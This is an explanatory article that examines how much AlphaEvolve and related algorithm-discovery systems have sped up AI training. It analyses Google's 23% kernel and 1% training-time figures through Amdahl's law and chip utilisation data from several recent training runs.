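# How much mathematics and algorithm-discovery systems have sped up AI training

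## What are algorithm-discovery systems, and what counts as a training speedup?

An algorithm-discovery system is a program that searches for better algorithms by proposing many pieces of code, scoring each one automatically and building on those that score best. The best-known example is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. It uses Gemini, Google's family of large language models (the kind of AI system behind chatbots), to write the code. Researchers have applied AlphaEvolve to open problems in mathematics and to the software and chips in Google's data centres, including code that helps to train Gemini, so Gemini models have helped to speed up their own training. How much that matters depends partly on what "speedup" means, because published speedup figures measure several different quantities.

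### The search loop

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure in which a person supplies a working program and marks the parts that the system may change. The initial program can be crude as long as it runs. The person also writes the evaluator, an automatic test that runs a candidate program and returns one or more scores. For a geometry problem, the evaluator might check that an arrangement of shapes is legal and return its density. For training code, it might run the code on a real chip and time it.

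The loop then runs without human input. The system draws one program from a store of earlier candidates, adds a few others as inspiration, and puts them all into a prompt along with their scores and any background the user has provided. A language model replies with edits, each pairing a piece of existing code with its replacement. The system applies the edits, runs the evaluator on the new program, saves promising results in the store, and repeats the process. It also keeps drawing on a variety of candidates, because always starting from the highest-scoring program would tend to trap the search near a single idea.

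Building on earlier attempts seems to improve results. When Novikov and colleagues instead gave the language model the same initial program every time, results fell well short of the full system's on both mathematical tasks they tried. *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) compares the method to hill-climbing, in which a search makes small changes to a solution and keeps the ones that help. AlphaEvolve changes programs instead. Calling a language model takes far more computation than making a random tweak, but the search can often succeed with thousands or even millions of times fewer candidates. Other developers have since released similar open-source systems, including OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve.

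The method is limited by its evaluator. It can't handle tasks that need manual experiments, and Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve sometimes struggles when the score does not improve smoothly. Compute is another limit. Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to use around 100 compute-hours to score one candidate, but a large training run takes far more. According to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the last stage of training for one recent model ran on about 10,500 chips for four weeks, which is roughly 7 million chip-hours if all of them ran throughout. No search can score thousands of candidates with full runs of that size. It has to score them on part of a run or on a small model, and somebody then has to work out how large the gain is at full size.

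### What a training run consists of

A language model contains a very large set of numbers, its parameters, and training adjusts them until the model performs well. The text comes in as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step, a batch of tokens goes through the model (the forward pass), and a second calculation works out how each parameter should change (the backward pass). The forward pass takes about two operations per parameter per token, a multiplication and an addition, and the backward pass takes about twice as many. This gives the usual estimate for a whole run, which Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a methods page from a research institute that tracks trends in AI, sets out as follows for a single pass over the data:

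training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Beam, the model in Reflection's report, has 501.3 billion parameters but uses only 23.4 billion for any one token. Reflection trained it on 23.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That figure covers only pretraining, the first and most general stage. A "midtraining" stage then increased how much text the model can take in at once. In the reinforcement learning stage that followed, Beam made more than 100 million attempts at tasks, and training favoured the attempts that scored well. The stages load the chips differently, so faster code that helps one stage may matter little in another.

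Most of the arithmetic in AI training is matrix multiplication, which combines two grids of numbers into a third. Each entry in the result comes from multiplying a row of the first grid by a column of the second, item by item, and adding up the products. A kernel is a small program that carries out one such operation on an AI chip. Training runs the same kernels over and over, so engineers work hard to make them fast.

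Much of that work concerns moving data. *How to Think About TPUs*, a chapter of Google DeepMind's online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, explains the problem for TPUs, Google's AI chips. A TPU has a large main memory and a much smaller memory close to the arithmetic unit, and the smaller one has about 22 times the bandwidth. Big matrices do not fit into the smaller memory, so the kernel uses a technique called tiling. It cuts the multiplication into blocks, copies a block of each matrix into the fast memory, multiplies them, and moves on to the next pair.

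The size of the blocks determines how often the chip has to load the same numbers again. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines*, another chapter of the textbook, gives a formula for this. If the kernel computes the result in blocks of *a* rows and *b* columns, using 16-bit numbers, then it performs roughly

*ab* / (*a* + *b*) operations per byte loaded.

Blocks of 128 by 128 give 64 operations per byte, and blocks of 512 by 512 give 256. One TPU model, the v5e, can perform about 240 operations in the time it takes to load a byte from main memory, so its arithmetic unit would be idle nearly three quarters of the time with the small blocks but could, in principle, stay busy with the large ones.

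Blocks have to fit in fast memory together with whatever else the kernel needs, so larger ones are not always better. Chips also handle some shapes more efficiently than others. MaxText's *Customizing model configs for TPUs*, the documentation of a library for training models, notes that Google's Trillium and Ironwood chips work best on 256-by-256 multiplications and that 128-by-128 ones halve their efficiency. According to Novikov and colleagues, engineers have usually chosen tile sizes in one of two ways. They either run a program that tries many sizes, and rerun it whenever the matrix shapes change, or write a general rule by hand, which requires detailed knowledge of the kernel and the hardware. AlphaEvolve's best-known contribution to Gemini's training is a better rule of this kind. The rule doesn't change the underlying mathematical operation, so a bad candidate can make the kernel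 slow but should not make its results wrong.

Many kernel results concern attention, the part of a model that relates each token to other tokens in the text. The computation attention requires grows with the square of the text's length (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026), whereas most of the model's other computation grows in proportion to length. Engineers most commonly implement attention with FlashAttention, which computes the exact result while moving less data between memories.

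### Four meanings of "speedup"

In the narrowest sense, a training speedup means that one kernel runs faster. Engineers calculate the speedup factor by dividing the running time of the earlier version (the baseline) by that of the new one. If a kernel that took 100 milliseconds becomes "23% faster", its speedup factor is 1.23 and it now takes 100 / 1.23 = 81.3 milliseconds, which is 18.7% less time. A kernel that took "23% less time" would finish in 77 milliseconds, a speedup factor of about 1.30. Press accounts often treat the two phrases as equivalent, but the difference between them grows with the percentage. A kernel that is "100% faster" takes 50% less time.

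A second meaning is that the whole training run finishes sooner. This end-to-end gain matters to a company that wants to release a model by a certain date. But a company can also shorten a run without making it more efficient, for example by renting twice as many chips to finish in half the time.

A training run may also become cheaper. Institutions ultimately care about cost in dollars, but it reflects several causes at once. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) lists four: better algorithms, better chips, cheaper cloud computing and fuller use of the chips. It gives the example of a public image-recognition contest in which the cost of training a model to a set accuracy fell by a factor of 184, from $2,323 to $12.60. The number of operations needed for that accuracy had fallen only about tenfold, over a different and longer period, so the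 contest figure would greatly overstate the improvement in algorithms.

The last meaning is algorithmic efficiency, where training needs less computation to reach the same performance. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) defines one method as twice as good as another if it gets the same result with half the computation. These gains come from changes to what the model computes or learns from, such as a new architecture, a better training procedure or better data.

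Algorithmic efficiency is harder to measure than the other three. A kernel's running time can be measured directly, but a method's efficiency may depend on the size of the model. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) contrasts an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold progress over ten years with a gain that could be as small as 20-fold for models trained with 10¹⁶ operations, a tiny amount by current standards. Some improvements help mainly at large scale, so any single figure for algorithmic efficiency applies to a particular scale, even if its source doesn't state one.

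### How the pieces fit together

One identity connects these quantities:

effective compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time × algorithmic efficiency

The first four terms give the physical computation in a run. Peak speed is the maximum number of operations a chip can perform per second. Utilisation is the share of that peak the run achieves, which Epoch AI puts at around 30–50% for large runs. The rest is lost while chips wait for data from memory or from one another. The fifth term converts the physical computation into the amount the baseline method would have needed for the same performance.

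Epoch AI estimates the physical compute behind ImageGPT, which OpenAI trained in 2020 using about 2,500 chip-days. Each chip had a peak speed of 125 trillion operations per second, so at an assumed utilisation of 0.30, training took 8.1 × 10²¹ operations. At a utilisation of 0.33, the same number of operations would have taken about 2,270 chip-days. OpenAI could have used that gain to finish sooner, rent fewer chips, or train on 10% more data in the same 2,500 chip-days. If instead a new method had halved the computation needed for the same performance, algorithmic efficiency would have doubled, and the original 2,500 chip-days would have counted as 1.6 × 10²² operations of effective compute.

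Different discoveries enter the identity at different places.

| Discovery | Term that changes |
|---|---|
| A faster kernel | Utilisation |
| A scheduler that fits more jobs onto the same machines | Number of chips available |
| A smaller, less power-hungry circuit | Peak speed or number of chips, if designers use the savings for more arithmetic |
| Reliable training with lower-precision numbers | Peak speed, since chips process such numbers faster |
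| A better architecture or training procedure | Algorithmic efficiency |

The first row follows from how engineers measure utilisation. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) defines it as the number of tokens processed per second, times the operations the model requires per token, divided by the hardware's peak speed. A faster kernel raises the number of tokens per second, but the model still requires the same operations per token and learns as much from each token as before. Utilisation therefore rises, while algorithmic efficiency doesn't change.

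AlphaEvolve also found a way to multiply certain small matrices with fewer multiplications than any comparable method. Although this is a new algorithm, any training time it saved would again show up as higher utilisation rather than belong in the last row, because the count of operations per token is based on the model's design and assumes standard multiplication.

Researchers differ on whether faster kernels count as algorithmic progress. Hernandez and Brown exclude better kernels and fuller use of chips from their measure, and give this as one reason it may understate progress. Ho and colleagues list FlashAttention among algorithmic improvements, although it computes the same attention as before, only faster and with less memory. But their estimate is based on model size, the amount of training data and performance, none of which changes when a kernel gets faster. Kernel gains therefore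 come on top of the published rates of algorithmic progress.

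## What did AlphaEvolve speed up, and how was it measured?

The main evidence about AlphaEvolve's effect on Gemini's training comes from a white paper Google DeepMind published in May 2025. In it, Novikov and colleagues describe four engineering projects at Google. One improved job scheduling in data centres and recovered 0.7% of the company's computing capacity, which isn't a training speedup. The others concerned a matrix-multiplication kernel, the attention operation and a circuit in Google's TPU chips. The paper gives a training-time figure only for the matrix-multiplication kernel, which AlphaEvolve made 23% faster on average, reducing Gemini's total training time by 1%.

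### The Gemini kernel

The kernel multiplies matrices of many shapes, and the best way to cut them into blocks depends on the shape. Three numbers define the cut: how many rows to take from the first matrix, how many columns to take from the second, and how far to go along the dimension the two matrices share. A tiling rule is code that takes the matrices' shapes and returns these three numbers.

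According to Novikov and colleagues, to write a good rule by hand an engineer has to know which shapes the chip's multiplication unit handles best, how much memory is available, how much memory neighbouring operations need, and which extra operations engineers have merged into the kernel. The engineer also has to know the finer details of the behaviour of the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip.

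AlphaEvolve's task was to rewrite the rule so that the kernel ran faster. The team automatically collected the shapes of realistic multiplications from the kernel's users and split them into two halves. AlphaEvolve used the first half to search for a better rule. When it proposed one, the evaluator ran the kernel on real TPUs with the tile sizes given by that rule, and scored the rule by how long the kernel took. The team used the second half to test whether the resulting rule also worked on shapes not used in the search.

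The search could have produced a rule that amounts to a table of good answers for the shapes on its list. The split would expose such a rule, because it would do well during the search but poorly on the second half. Timing the kernel on real chips was also a sound choice, because an evaluator that estimated the running time from a formula could have rewarded rules that only seemed fast because of errors in the formula.

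The new rule beat Google's existing expert-written rule by an average of 23%, and the team deployed it in production. Two language models wrote the code. Gemini 2.0 Flash quickly generated many candidates, and Gemini 2.0 Pro made fewer but better suggestions.

### How strong the evidence is

The two headline figures are harder to interpret than the design of the search. Novikov and colleagues describe the 23% as an average "across all kernels", but their experiment concerned one kernel, so it is presumably an average over input shapes. They don't explain how they weighted the shapes, which could make a large difference. Suppose a job spends 90 milliseconds on one shape and 10 on another, and a new rule speeds up only the second, by 46%. The average speedup over the two shapes is 23%, but the total time falls from 100 milliseconds to 96.8, a speedup of about 3%. If the largest gains fell on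 the most common shapes instead, the simple average would understate the saving. It's also unclear whether the average covers all the shapes or only those in the test half, which would be stronger evidence.

The 1% figure has a similar problem. Novikov and colleagues call it a "corresponding" reduction in overall training time and describe no separate experiment. They may have timed real training steps under the old and new rules, or calculated the figure from the kernel's speedup and its share of training time. Direct timing would be more convincing, because a faster kernel doesn't shorten a step if the chips then have to wait for something else. Rounding also matters for such a small number, since anything from 0.5% to 1.5% rounds to 1%. The team printed the new scheduling rule in full and reported that measurements after deployment confirmed the simulated gain, but gave no comparable account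 of the tiling rule.

Novikov and colleagues compare AlphaEvolve's rule with the expert-written one but not with an autotuner, a program that tries many tile sizes and keeps the fastest. They argue that rerunning an autotuner for every new shape interrupts research, which is a real nuisance for someone who tries new model designs every day. But a large training run may repeat the same shapes for weeks, so tuning them once would take little time by comparison. If an autotuner would have found equally good tile sizes, the 23% speedup is due as much to the old rule being weak as to AlphaEvolve. The 1% would still be a real saving as long as Gemini's training had been using the old rule.

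The unseen shapes came from the same collection as the shapes used to find the rule, so the test shows only that the rule works on other shapes of the kind Google's engineers were using at the time. A later model with very different shapes, or a new generation of TPU, could need a new rule.

Novikov and colleagues also give no running times in milliseconds or days, and they don't identify the TPU generation or the version of Gemini whose training became shorter, so readers can't convert the 1% into chip-hours or dollars. (1% of the roughly 7 million chip-hours in the last stage of Beam's training would be 70,000.) All the figures are Google's own measurements. Outsiders can't readily check them without Google's kernel, its old rule and its collection of shapes, none of which the team released with the paper.

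In *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* (2025), Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, called the gains in Google's infrastructure impressive but wrote that he couldn't evaluate them in depth, partly because Google had given too little information and partly because he is not an expert in these areas. He asked the team to publish how much human time and computing it had used and how many attempts it had made with different settings, for failures as well as successes.

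The question about failures seems the most important. Davis pointed out that the team had described the 13 mathematical problems on which AlphaEvolve set a record but not the other 37 or more that it attempted. Similarly, if the team tried AlphaEvolve on many kernels and reported the best result, an engineer should expect a speedup smaller than 23% from the next one. This selection would matter less for the 1% figure, which describes a saving in Gemini's training rather than a typical result. The amount of computing used by the search is probably a smaller concern. Timing a matrix multiplication takes a fraction of a second and AlphaEvolve typically needs thousands of candidates, so the search probably used far less computing than 1% of a large training run.

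### Faster attention in a model that serves users

The larger percentages in the white paper come from a different project, in which AlphaEvolve worked on FlashAttention, the standard implementation of attention. Google's engineers write the FlashAttention kernel in fairly readable code, and a compiler called XLA translates it in stages into instructions for a particular chip. Developers don't normally edit the intermediate versions, which are meant for debugging and which the compiler has already heavily optimised. Novikov and colleagues had AlphaEvolve edit these versions directly, along with the code that prepares the inputs to attention and processes its outputs.

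Changing the code this way can introduce errors, whereas choosing new tile sizes should not. The evaluator therefore compared every candidate with the original code on random inputs. Human experts then confirmed that the final version gave correct results for all possible inputs.

The attention kernel became 32% faster and the surrounding steps became 15% faster. Novikov and colleagues don't give a figure for the two together, but it has to lie between 15% and 32%. If the kernel took up a fraction *f* of the original running time, and both percentages are speedup factors, then

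combined speedup factor = 1 / (*f* / 1.32 + (1 − *f*) / 1.15).

If the kernel and the other steps each accounted for half of the total time, the combined gain would be about 23%, which is unrelated to the 23% for the Gemini kernel.

Neither result is a training speedup, because AlphaEvolve optimised the code for one configuration of a model that Google uses for inference, which means running a finished model to respond to requests. The model ran on GPUs, the type of chip Nvidia is best known for, while the Gemini training kernel ran on TPUs. Inference needs only the forward pass, and training also needs the backward pass, which has its own attention code.

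A faster inference kernel could in principle speed up reinforcement learning, because the model has to generate a very large number of attempts at tasks during that stage, but the benefit would depend on how engineers organise the work. In a November 2026 post on training benchmarks, Google describes a reinforcement learning run on 640 TPUs that generated code and trained on the results at the same time. The training chips spent less than 3% of their time waiting, so generating code faster could save little time in a run like that, although it might let Google use fewer chips to generate the code. Novikov and colleagues do not report using the attention kernel in any training.

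### Differences between the paper and the announcement

Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve in a blog post the same month as the white paper by Novikov and colleagues. The same projects appear in both, but some of the details differ.

| Result | White paper | Announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini kernel | 23% faster on average | 23% faster |
| Gemini's training time | 1% less | 1% less |
| Attention kernel | 32% faster in one configuration | "Up to" 32.5% faster |
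| Steps around attention | 15% faster | No figure |
| Time to optimise a kernel | From several months to days | From weeks to days |
| TPU circuit | Other design software also found the change | No mention of this |

The half-point difference for attention hardly matters and may be due to rounding. But "up to" usually means the best of several results, and the paper gives only one result, for one configuration. The announcement also presents the attention result directly after the saving in Gemini's training, under the heading "Enhancing AI training and inference", which makes it easy to mistake one for the other.

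The 1% came from the tiling rule. AlphaEvolve separately found an algorithm that multiplies 4-by-4 matrices with 48 multiplications. The Algorithmic Bridge, an online newsletter, confused the two results when it credited the 1% to "a better matrix multiplication algorithm" that improved on an earlier DeepMind system.

### The saving in engineering time

The two accounts differ most on engineering time. In the white paper, Novikov and colleagues write that AlphaEvolve cut the time to optimise the kernel from "several months of dedicated engineering effort" to days of automated experiments. In the announcement, the starting point is weeks of expert effort. If "days" means five days, the reduction is 12-fold from two months but only about fourfold from three weeks.

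Both versions appear to be estimates. Novikov and colleagues don't describe a trial in which engineers worked on the same kernel without AlphaEvolve. Both versions also compare people's working time, in months or weeks, with a program's running time, in days. Someone still has to collect the shapes, write the evaluator and check the result. Davis adds that AlphaEvolve has many settings, and that finding good ones may take an unknown amount of experience and experimentation. The labour saved could therefore be less than either version suggests, or more if the engineers can reuse the evaluator for the next chip.

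Novikov and colleagues give faster kernel development for new hardware as one of the main reasons for the project. On its own, getting this particular improvement sooner would save little training time. If Google got a rule that cuts training time by 1% three months early, and trained continuously over those months, it would save about one day of training. Saving engineering time matters more if a new chip needs many new kernels at once, or if it runs far below its potential until they are ready. Engineers who no longer tune tile sizes can also work on something else. The paper has no figures for any of these benefits.

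### A change to a TPU circuit

AlphaEvolve also worked on the design of a TPU. Chip designers describe circuits in a specialised language called Verilog, and synthesis software turns the description into an arrangement of physical components. Novikov and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve the Verilog code for an arithmetic circuit in the TPU's matrix-multiplication unit, aiming to reduce the circuit's area and power use without changing what it computes. Engineers had already optimised the code heavily, but AlphaEvolve found a simple rewrite that removed some unnecessary bits. TPU designers confirmed that the circuit still worked correctly, and Google included the change in an upcoming chip.

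The paper says that synthesis tools had independently caught the same improvement later in the design process. The finished chip would therefore probably have been much the same without AlphaEvolve. Novikov and colleagues reasonably argue that the result still shows AlphaEvolve can improve a design at an early stage, but it isn't evidence of a faster chip. They don't report how much area or power was saved, or estimate any effect on training. Davis had found no sign that anyone had used AlphaEvolve to write code in a language other than Python, and this project answers that doubt.

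Google has since described AlphaEvolve's work on circuits more enthusiastically. In December 2025, *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025) said that AlphaEvolve had sped up the design of the next generation of TPUs by finding more efficient arithmetic circuits. In a May 2026 update by Novikov and colleagues, Jeff Dean, the chief scientist of Google DeepMind and Google Research, described a circuit design "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into its next-generation TPUs. He may have meant the 2025 rewrite or a later one. The word "counterintuitive" suggests a later one, since the 2025 rewrite removed unnecessary bits that standard software also caught. But the update doesn't describe the circuit or give any measurement.

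### What Google has reported since

The December 2025 post repeated the original figures for Gemini. In the May 2026 update, Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve has gone from pilot tests to a core part of Google's infrastructure, and that engineers regularly use it to optimise the design of new TPUs. In two days, it also helped find better cache replacement policies, the rules that decide which data to discard when a small, fast memory is full. Earlier efforts had taken people months. In Spanner, Google's database system, AlphaEvolve cut the amount of data written to storage for each request by 20%. It also contributed to new compiler methods that reduced the storage space taken up by software by nearly 9%.

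None of these results measures training time. Reducing the data a database writes or the space software takes up can save money, but neither speeds up a training run by a known amount. The changes to TPU design could eventually matter more, since a better chip speeds up every run that uses it, but the update includes no performance figures for them. When Google Cloud made AlphaEvolve generally available in July 2026, *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) repeated the results for the TPU circuit, Spanner and software size. Neither 2026 post has a new figure for Gemini's training time, although both include results from outside customers.

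The 9% reduction in software size depends heavily on the baseline. It probably comes from *Magellan* (Chen, Novikov and colleagues, 2026), a system that uses AlphaEvolve to improve compilers. Magellan evolved a new rule for when a compiler should replace a function call with a copy of the function's code, and the rule shrank more than ten of Google's programs by an average of 8.79%. But Google was already using a neural network to make this decision, and the network achieved 8.52%. Compared with the network, the new rule made the programs only about 0.3% smaller. The rule's other advantage is that it is ordinary code that engineers can read and maintain.

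Magellan was less successful at making programs run faster. Starting from a trivial rule and using Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search levelled off at 2.4% slower than the compiler's existing rule. After about a week with the newer Gemini 3 Pro, it had only matched the existing rule. It beat that rule, by 0.61%, only when Chen and colleagues gave it the older model's best attempt as a starting point. The existing rule was the product of decades of manual work, and the test measured the running time of a complete, large program. Such a small gain under those conditions suggests that the 23% gain for the tiling rule was partly due to an easier target.

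Chen and colleagues also tried Magellan on XLA, the compiler that prepares Google's AI models to run on TPUs, which brings the work closer to training. One task was to find a rule for choosing among equivalent ways of carrying out a model's calculations. Magellan's rule beat hand-designed ones by 7% on estimated cost, not running time. Another task was to decide how to divide a model among many chips, where a poor division makes them spend too long exchanging data. After a week of searching, Magellan performed about as well as the top entries in a public contest. The contest scored entries with a formula for computation and communication costs, and its organisers had not yet finished connecting the methods to XLA. Chen and colleagues describe these results as preliminary and don't report an effect on any model's training time.

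Google has also built MaxKernel, a separate system for TPU kernels. *Google MaxKernel Boosts TPU Throughput by 2.32x* (Voss, 2026) reports that the system made eight production kernels 2.32 times as fast as human-written versions on average. This speedup, too, is for individual kernels rather than a training run.

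## Why did a 23% faster kernel shorten training by only 1%?

The 23% speedup applies to one kernel, while the 1% reduction applies to Gemini's total training time. The figures are consistent if the kernel accounted for about 5% of that total, because speeding up one part of a process normally saves time only in that part. Computer engineers call this general rule Amdahl's law.

### Amdahl's law

Suppose a training run takes one unit of time, and one part of it takes a fraction *f*. Everything else takes 1 − *f*. If engineers make the part *s* times as fast, it takes *f*/*s*, and the rest takes as long as before. So

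new time = (1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*,

and the time saved is

*f* × (1 − 1/*s*).

Novikov and colleagues report the 1% saving and the 23% kernel speedup, so we can solve for *f*, the kernel's share of training time. If 23% faster means a speedup factor *s* of 1.23, then 1 − 1/*s* is 0.187, and the kernel took 0.01 / 0.187 = 5.3% of training time. If it means 23% less time, the share was 0.01 / 0.23 = 4.3%.

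With a share of 5.3%, further work on the kernel soon stops paying off:

| Kernel's speedup factor | Training time saved |
|---|---|
| 1.23 | 1.0% |
| 2 | 2.7% |
| 10 | 4.8% |
| Infinite | 5.3% |

Even if the kernel had taken no time, training would have been only about 5% shorter. Repeating the same speedup also saves less each time. After the first speedup, the kernel takes up 4.4% of a slightly shorter run, so a second 23% speedup would save 0.8%. To cut training time by 10%, engineers would need 23% speedups in code that accounts for more than half of the run.

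### How far to trust the 5%

Google has not published the kernel's share of training time, so the share here is an inference. The 1% saving may be rounded from anything between 0.5% and 1.5%, which would put the share between 2.7% and 8%. The 23% is also an average over the kernel's inputs, and Google may not have weighted it by the time each input takes. If the kernel's total running time fell by less than the average suggests, the kernel must have taken up a larger share of training time to save the same 1%. For example, a time-weighted speedup of 10% would imply a share of 11%.

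A share of 5% may seem low, since most of the arithmetic in training is matrix multiplication. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), a report from Nvidia on its training software, reports that matrix multiplication takes about 70% of running time for one large model, Llama 3 405B, and under 50% for another, DeepSeek-V3. If Gemini is similar, either this kernel did only a small part of the multiplication, or it did much more and its average speedup, weighted by running time, was far below 23%. A kernel that took half of the training time would need a speedup of only about 2% to shorten training by 1%.

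The first explanation seems more likely, because a large model can use several kernels for different kinds of multiplication, and Novikov and colleagues describe this one only as "important". But the published figures don't rule out the second. The difference matters for future gains, because further speeding up a kernel that takes up 5% of the run would save little, whereas a much better version of one that takes up half of the run could still save a lot.

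### What else fills a training run

Llama 3 405B is a dense model, which uses every parameter to process every token. DeepSeek-V3 and Beam are mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many smaller networks, called experts. This reduces the arithmetic per token, but it splits the multiplications into smaller pieces that use the chip less efficiently. Choosing experts and rearranging the tokens also adds about 9% to a layer's running time, even after optimisation, according to the Nvidia report.

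The experts usually sit on different chips, so tokens must be sent between chips. In a model like DeepSeek-V3, whose experts are spread over several machines, this communication can take up to 60% of training time without optimisation. Good software greatly reduces this share. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Allen Institute for AI rebuilt its training software for such models. In a test on four chips, moving tokens between experts took 14.8% of the time.

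Saving memory can also slow training. Training normally keeps the intermediate results of the forward pass because the backward pass needs them. If they don't fit in memory, the chip can discard them and recalculate them later. When Tao and colleagues did this throughout their model, peak memory use fell by a quarter, but the chips processed 21% fewer tokens per second. They accept this slowdown for their largest models, which would not otherwise fit.

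AI chips also sit idle between kernels. An ordinary processor has to launch each kernel, and if the kernels are short, the AI chip can finish one before the next is ready. One remedy, which doesn't require faster kernels, is to record a sequence of launches and replay it with much less work for the processor. Tao and colleagues cite a result from Nvidia's software in which this made training of a DeepSeek-V3 configuration about 10% faster but used roughly 7 GB of extra memory.

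Even record-keeping can take a lot of time at scale. Reflection found that collecting measurements from about 6,000 chips took around 15 seconds per measured step, so at first it collected them only once every 100 steps. A new collection system cut the time to about one second.

Finally, large runs break down. The *Beam Model Technical Report* says that pretraining took 21.9 days on 6,144 chips and that only 77% of this time went into steps that contributed to the finished model. Reflection used the cluster for other purposes for 1.7 days, and the job had to recover from interruptions 103 times. Training typically resumed within ten minutes of an interruption but took another half hour or more to get back to nearly full speed. Including this slow recovery, a typical restart set training back by about an hour.

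For the last fifth of the run, Reflection relaunched the job with better fault detection and a different schedule for saving progress, among other fixes. The productive share of the time rose from 73.2% to 92.3%, so the same progress would take 21% less time. That is far more than the tiling rule saved at Google. Some of the gain may have been luck, since the last stretch lasted only 3.4 days, and the earlier figure may include time when the cluster was doing other work. The result still suggests that a company with an unreliable cluster could gain more from fixing it than from a better kernel.

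### When work overlaps

The simple form of Amdahl's law assumes that the parts of a run happen one after another. But engineers try to make chips calculate and communicate at the same time, and a step then ends only when the slower of the two has finished. Suppose the calculation in a step takes 80 milliseconds and the communication takes 100. Making the calculation 23% faster cuts it to 65 milliseconds, but the step still takes 100. If the calculation takes 100 milliseconds and the communication 90, the same speedup shortens the calculation by 19 milliseconds but the step by only 10.

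Uneven work between chips has a similar effect. A router may send many more tokens to some experts than to others. The chips with less to do then wait for the busiest one, so faster code saves time only if it speeds up that chip.

Tao and colleagues give an example in which the CPU was the bottleneck. They tested a short operation with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. The 8-bit version was more than twice as fast when the AI chip replayed a recorded sequence of kernels, but it was slower than the 16-bit version when the CPU launched every kernel in the usual way.

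Overlapping communication with calculation can also save little time. Tao and colleagues split each batch in two so that the chips could calculate on one half while they moved tokens for the other. Hiding all of the communication would have raised the number of tokens per second by at most 17%, or about 15% after allowing for communication that already overlapped with calculation, but the actual gain was 1%. Calculation and communication compete for the same parts of the chip, so both slowed down when they ran together. The communication kernels took nearly twice as long in total, and the matrix multiplications took 20% longer, partly because splitting the batch made each multiplication smaller and less efficient.

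Tao and colleagues decided that a 1% gain didn't justify the more complicated schedule. Google did adopt the change behind its own 1% gain, which is reasonable because the new tiling rule just replaced an old one. Whether a small gain is worth having depends a lot on how much work it takes to maintain. Tao and colleagues tested only one configuration, and they don't claim that overlapping is useless in general.

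Interactions can also make a gain larger. Beam's software originally used a normalisation kernel, which rescales numbers to keep them in a suitable range. This kernel took up so much of each chip that communication running alongside it stalled. Reflection replaced it with a faster version that left room for the communication, and the time per step fell by 10%. Timing the kernel alone would have missed much of that benefit.

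These cases make the kernel's share of Gemini's training time more uncertain. If Google measured the 1% on real training steps, overlap may have hidden part of the kernel's gain, in which case the share was more than 5%. If the new tile sizes also helped neighbouring operations, the share was smaller. AlphaEvolve's evaluator timed only the kernel, so the search could not favour a rule that made the kernel slightly slower but the whole step faster.

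### The ceiling on faster code

Utilisation limits how much this work can speed up training. If a run uses 40% of its chips' peak speed, code that kept every chip at its peak all the time would make it 1 / 0.40 = 2.5 times as fast. A saving of 1% in training time raises utilisation from 40% to 40.4%, and it would take about 91 such savings in a row to reach the peak. Any further speedup would require changing the chips, the number format or the amount of arithmetic.

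Novikov and colleagues don't report Gemini's utilisation, but other developers have published theirs. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) cites 38–43% for Llama 3.1, Meta's 2024 family of dense models, trained on Nvidia H100 chips. *Neurograf v1* (2026), a report on small Romanian language models, gives about 48–52% for the mid-sized ones, which were trained on four H100s. Tao and colleagues reached 31–40% with mixture-of-experts models on 16 to 512 of the newer B300 chips. Beam's pretraining reached 21% at its steady speed and averaged 18% when the slow recovery after restarts is included.

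| Training run | Utilisation | Greatest possible speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Neurograf, mid-sized models | 48–52% | 1.9–2.1 times |
| Llama 3.1 | 38–43% | 2.3–2.6 times |
| Olmo-core test configurations | 31–40% | 2.5–3.3 times |
| Beam, pretraining at steady speed | 21% | 4.8 times |
| Beam, pretraining on average | 18% | 5.6 times |
| Beam, midtraining on texts of up to 32,000 tokens | 13.7% | 7.3 times |
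| Beam, midtraining on texts of up to 512,000 tokens | 7.7% | 13 times |

So 40% is a fair figure for a well-tuned run, but recent mixture-of-experts models can fall far below it. The rows aren't strictly comparable. Tao and colleagues report the best rates they observed and assigned tokens to experts at random, which spreads the work evenly. With a real router, one configuration was about 1% slower and another about 9% slower. Reflection leaves the core arithmetic of attention out of its count. That arithmetic is only about 2% of the total in pretraining, but it grows quickly with the length of the text, so the midtraining figures understate how busy the chips were.

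It seems possible to close some of the gap. The Nvidia report gives 1,233 trillion operations per second per chip for DeepSeek-V3 on GB300s, the type of chip that trained Beam. That is about 55% of the peak Reflection uses in its calculation. But this is a benchmark result for a different model. The true utilisation may also be lower, because Nvidia's software can train with 8-bit or 4-bit numbers, for which the chip's peak is higher.

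Real programs are unlikely to reach the ceilings in the table, because advertised peak speeds can be unattainable. *LLMQ* (2025), which describes software for training on cheaper chips, reports that a single large matrix multiplication on Nvidia's L40S reached only about three quarters of the advertised peak. If that were the practical limit, a run at 40% utilisation could become at most 1.9 times as fast. Other chips in the same tests slightly exceeded their advertised peak, so the practical limit depends on the hardware. Models that recalculate intermediate results to save memory also have less room to improve, since utilisation doesn't count the repeated work as useful.

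Scaling efficiency measures how much of the expected speed remains as the number of chips grows. In its November 2026 benchmark results, Google reports 96% scaling efficiency on up to 4,096 TPUs. A run with such a high figure may still be far from the ceiling, because chips that each run at 20% of their peak could scale almost perfectly.

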